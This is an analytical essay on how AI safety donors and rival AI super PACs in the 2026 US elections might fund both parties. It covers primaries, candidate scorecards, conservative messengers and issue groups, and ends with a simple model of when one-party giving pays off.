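Having two arms also didn't protect Leading the Future from partisan attacks. Trump's allies resented its help for Democrats, and a White House official told NBC News that its donors should think twice. One of the network's two leaders used to work for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* The Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a coalition letter urging Democrats to refuse the network's help because "Donald Trump's biggest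 backers" paid for it. Critics on both sides cared more about the people behind the network than about which arm paid for an advertisement. Republicans could write a similar letter about Public First, since its named donors have mostly helped Democrats.

Displeasing the president may do less harm than it seems. Innovation Council Action, the rival group loyal to Trump, claimed to have $100 million. But almost three months after the group launched, Transformer could find no record that it had spent anything on elections or on Meta and Google ads.

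### Equal amounts

A network can go further and fund its Republican and Democratic arms equally, as Leading the Future did when it gave $20 million to each. Equal funding lets donors give a simple answer to anyone who calls the cause partisan.

But spending equally on both parties may still give a network more influence in one of them. Suppose a network spends $10 million on each party, at $1 million per candidate, in a year when Democrats do well. If seven of its ten Democrats win and only three of its ten Republicans do, it will have more than twice as many Democratic allies in Congress as Republican ones. Something like this may have happened in 2026, when most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to Stan. At the odds in this example, the network would have had to spend $6 million on Democrats and $14 million on Republicans to expect the same number of winners in each party.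 It would then expect 4.2 winners in each, or 8.4 in all instead of 10.

That could still be a good trade. Democrats will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes in the new Congress, so a fourth Republican ally in the Senate could matter more than several extra Democrats in the House. The best split for passing a law depends on which votes are missing, and it will rarely be even.

Many donors also dislike giving to candidates they oppose on abortion, immigration or Trump. One proposal, from a forum discussion about donations and careers, is for each donor to give only to the party they prefer. Both parties would still get money, and donors would keep the chance of a political appointment under one of them. But the best candidates in each party would get roughly half as much as they would if every donor gave to them.

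Having each donor specialise in one party only works if the movement has enough donors on each side. If AI company employees did this, their total giving would probably favour Democrats as heavily as their direct gifts already seem to. A network can correct the imbalance if some donors let it decide where their money goes. Public First, for example, sent about a third of its anonymous money to the Republican arm.

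### Allies in both parties' primaries

The two AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries, by Sledge's count, and $21.3 million of that went to the Bores race. Party leaders have little reason to object to spending in safe seats, since they will hold them anyway. In Texas, the networks supported candidates from both parties but mainly Republicans, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Most of the Texas money went to candidates who wanted fewer rules, and some went to those who wanted stronger ones.

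By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to a CNBC article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. These records are less impressive if the networks mostly backed candidates who were already likely to win. Fortune (2026) looked at 35 elections and concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money, although Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told the magazine it was too early to call any strategy a success or a failure.

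Money may sometimes decide a primary. Al Olszewski, a Montana Republican, told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed" after a super PAC in Leading the Future's network spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. But he lost by 30 points, which is probably too much for the ads alone to explain.

A bigger problem is that the winners may not do what the donors want. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, was one of the main beneficiaries of Leading the Future, but after the election he called for "federal guardrails", NDTV Profit reports. Advertisements about other subjects don't commit a candidate to anything on AI. Public First seems to have done better. Valerie Foushee promised after her win to regulate chatbots, and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Public First may have chosen people who already agreed with it, which is a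 sensible use of the money but isn't evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

Supporting a party's politicians is also safer than attacking them. AIPAC's campaigns against two Democrats did a lot to make the group look like a Republican lobby. Public First's Republican arm spent only about a tenth of its money opposing Republicans, so it is likely to cause less resentment.

Carson promised in June that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios. That promise is hard to keep to both parties at once. Miller and colleagues found that both networks largely withdrew from general elections, where a Republican ally in a close district needs the most help. If Public First had spent heavily to save Republican allies in November, Republicans would have had good evidence that it was neutral, but Democrats would have accused it of trying to cost them seats.

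### Scorecards and questionnaires

A scorecard grades politicians on the votes or positions a group cares about. When Leading the Future launched, it planned to have an allied non-profit rate lawmakers' positions on AI, according to Newstalk ZB. Innovation Council Action planned to score politicians on their loyalty to Trump's agenda, so its scorecard could hardly have been a way to work with both parties.

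Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* reports that Public First Action uses a questionnaire to ask candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general where they stand on transparency, protecting children, effects on workers, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between state and federal rules. A donor who publishes a test like this in advance and helps everyone who passes has a good reply to a charge of favouritism. If more Democrats than Republicans pass, people can see why Democrats got more of the money.

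The designer of the test can still decide which party does well. A Republican senator might support independent audits of AI models, limits on chip exports, protections for children online and the right of states to pass AI laws, but oppose a halt to data-centre construction and a pause in AI development. She would score 100 on a scorecard covering the four policies she supports. If the group replaced the chip limits and child protections with the halt and the pause, she would score 50 without having changed any of her views.

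A strict test can also exclude useful allies. Public First Action's first advertisement supported two proposals by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, her children's online safety bill and her TRUMP America AI Act. According to Axios, the AI act would put into law the president's call for a national framework, made in an order aimed at state AI laws. If Public First had judged her only on preemption, it might have lost one of the Republicans most willing to challenge the technology industry.

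Scorecards don't prevent polarization either. The League of Conservation Voters was already scoring members of Congress in the 1970s, when the parties were fairly close on environmental issues, and the parties moved apart anyway. Once a party has turned against a cause, its politicians may boast about a low score.

### Conservative and religious messengers

Donors can also fund messages about AI from people Republican voters already trust, instead of funding candidates. The solar geoengineering experiment suggests that this helps only a little. But many conservatives may never have heard the case for AI safety from anyone they know, so repeated messages could have a larger effect than a single survey can measure.

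Some conservative groups are already interested. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, told its readers about Public First's launch. In 2025 a self-described conservative psychology professor spoke about superintelligence at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 attendees, including many Trump administration staff. He had found that many people weren't worried about extinction because it seemed speculative or far off, so he spent most of the talk on what superintelligent AI would do to education, work, marriage and religion even if people survived it. He said the audience asked good questions and conservative media followed up, but that is his own impression, and people who choose a session on AI are probably easier to interest than most Republicans.

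His speech also shows the risk of adapting a message to one side. He described most American AI developers as liberal atheists from the San Francisco Bay Area and called on conservatives to destroy the industry's influence in Washington. That may work well with national conservatives, but the description probably also fits many of Public First's donors, and the speech could alienate liberals who see a recording.

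An organisation can lose credibility by taking money from donors its audience distrusts. *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article on the conservative news site The Daily Signal, criticised organisations that work with Anthropic on election safeguards for taking money from left-leaning funders. One was the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Its president, Zach Graves, replied that no funder provides more than 10 percent of its revenue and that both parties are divided over AI.

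A cap like that is a good defence, but it limits how much a donor can give. If a conservative group raises $1 million from other people, a safety donor could give it only about $111,000 before the gift exceeded 10 percent of the total. Donors with tens of millions would have to find dozens of such groups, or first help existing ones raise more money from other conservatives.

### Keeping to one issue

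This option is mainly about what the movement's members say in public, and it costs almost nothing. Some members argue that AI safety should take part only in the politics it needs, such as rules on computing power, licensing, export controls and treaties, and that prominent advocates should stop commenting on housing, immigration and the Middle East. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone but spends much of the day arguing about zoning may not seem to believe the warning. Each unrelated opinion also gives someone on the other side a reason to stop listening, as Heninger thinks happened to environmental groups.

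Critics reply that the movement has already been too wary of the left. One thinks people who care about safety would have been more suspicious of commercial AI companies if they had joined left-wing politics instead of working for those companies. Others believe society's failure to coordinate causes both AI risk and many other problems, so they don't accept that the other subjects are unrelated.

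It is also hard to say which issues count as AI safety. A halt to data-centre construction could slow AI development, and many more voters care about data centres than about testing rules. Campaigning on data centres would give safety groups their best chance of a popular following, but it would also draw them into a fight that Democrats have already used to win elections.

A donor who judges candidates on a single issue can look more partisan, as AIPAC did when it endorsed Republicans who had voted against certifying the 2020 election. An AI safety group that judged candidates only on AI could end up supporting someone whom half the country finds unacceptable. The other party's politicians would notice, though most voters wouldn't.

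### Issue groups instead of candidates

Donors can also fund polling, lobbying and public education on the condition that none of the money is spent on elections, as Anthropic did with its gifts to Public First Action. This spending produces no list of candidates that opponents could sort by party. An issue group can also work with whoever holds power after an election, while a group that has spent money against a politician may struggle to get a meeting with them.

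People who want to keep AI safety out of party politics have proposed other things that donors could fund:

- a confidential database where AI companies report safety incidents, similar to the system that pilots use
- meetings of experts, sometimes with ordinary citizens, to work out standards before the parties take sides
- yearly briefings for politicians of both parties
- early access to new research for journalists with different politics
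- a neutral relationship with researchers who study bias in AI, whose work people already associate with the left

The person who made these proposals called them tentative and used language models to find and summarise the research behind them. But the experiments in which plain information weakened the influence of party cues support the general idea.

The proposals work best while experts and officials control a subject and few voters follow it. That stage is probably over for AI in Washington, but it may not be in states where the subject is still new. Expert agreement also doesn't protect a legislator from an $8 million campaign against her. If safety donors gave only to issue groups, the industry could spend against their allies unopposed.

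Issue groups can also lose credibility because they may hide their donors. Citation Needed notes that some critics think Anthropic is pushing for rules that would help its own business. The industry has the same problem. Transformer reports that Perplexity, an AI company barred from spending on elections because it is a government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a separate legal entity. People who learn of such arrangements may not be reassured by a company's promise to keep its money out of campaigns.

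### When one-party giving would pay

A simple model shows what a donor would have to believe for one-party giving to be a mistake. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose that if donors give evenly to both parties, there is a 40 percent chance the parties will divide over AI anyway. A federal testing law has a 30 percent chance of passing if they don't divide and a 15 percent chance if they do. The law's overall chance of passing is then 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 15 = 24 percent.

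Now suppose that donors who give to only one party can pick better opportunities, which adds 3 points to the law's chance whether or not the parties split. If the risk of a split stayed at 40 percent, the overall chance of a law would rise to 27 percent. But one-party giving may make a split more likely, and because a split lowers the law's chance by 15 points, each extra point of risk lowers the overall chance by 0.15 points. One-party giving is therefore better only if it raises the risk of a split by less than 20 points, to below 60 percent.

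The general rule is:

**break-even rise in the risk of a split = gain from one-party giving ÷ loss from a split**

Here the break-even rise in the risk of a split is 0.03 ÷ 0.15 = 0.20. It is smaller if a split would do more damage. If the law had only a 5 percent chance of passing after a split, the loss would be 25 points instead of 15. The break-even rise would then be 0.03 ÷ 0.25 = 0.12, so one-party giving would be worthwhile only if the risk stayed below 52 percent.

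| Type of giving | Risk of a split | Chance of a law, if it is 15% after a split | Chance of a law, if it is 5% after a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40% | 24% | 20% |
| One party | 40% | 27% | 23% |
| One party | 50% | 25.5% | 20.5% |
| One party | 52% | 25.2% | 20% |
| One party | 60% | 24% | 18% |
| One party | 80% | 21% | 13% |

*The chances in the last two columns after a split are for balanced giving. One-party giving adds 3 points to each.*

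The result depends just as much on the size of the gain. If one-party giving added only 1 point, a rise in the risk of about 7 points would cancel that gain in the first version, and a rise of 4 points would cancel it in the second.

The loss from a split can also be close to zero. In California, Democrats can pass a law without Republican votes, so a split would do little harm there. It would also do little harm to a donor who mainly wants to stop Congress from overriding state laws, since 41 senators from one party can do that. If a split causes no loss, one-party giving comes out ahead however much it raises the risk of a split. Even a small loss might not matter. The risk can rise by at most 60 points, from 40 to 100 percent, so a loss below 5 points could never cancel a 3-point gain.

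The loss could even be negative, meaning that a partisan split would raise the chance of a law. That might happen if Democrats made AI safety a priority, won the presidency and both chambers, and ended the filibuster. Giving to one party would then help even if its only effect was to make a split more likely. But a split would hurt a donor who wants a federal law before 2029, because Trump can veto anything that only Democrats support. For that donor, the chance of a law after a split may be closer to 5 percent than 15, or even lower.

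The model counts a law as a success even if the next government repeals it, so it probably makes one-party giving look better than it is when repeal is likely. A donor could correct for this by using the chance that a law will still be in force in ten years instead of the chance that it passes. The model also assumes that the gain is the same whether or not the parties split, but allies in one party may be worth less if the other party can block everything they propose.

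Nobody has measured how much one-party giving raises the risk of a split. In the first version of the model, a split happens in 40 of 100 possible futures even with balanced giving. One-party giving would have to cause a split in 20 of the other 60 to cancel its benefit. That would be a very large effect if few voters hear about the donations, but a less surprising one if the president treats them as a sign of disloyalty.

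The rise in the risk of a partisan split may also depend on how donors spend the money. For example, helping an ally in a safe Democratic primary might raise the law's chance of passing by 2 points and the risk of a split by 5 points. If a split lowers the law's chance by 15 points, as in the first version, that is a net gain of 1.25 points. Advertising against Republican senators in November might add 3 points to the law's chance and 30 points to the risk of a split, for a net loss of 1.5 points. Both would appear in the records as money for Democrats.
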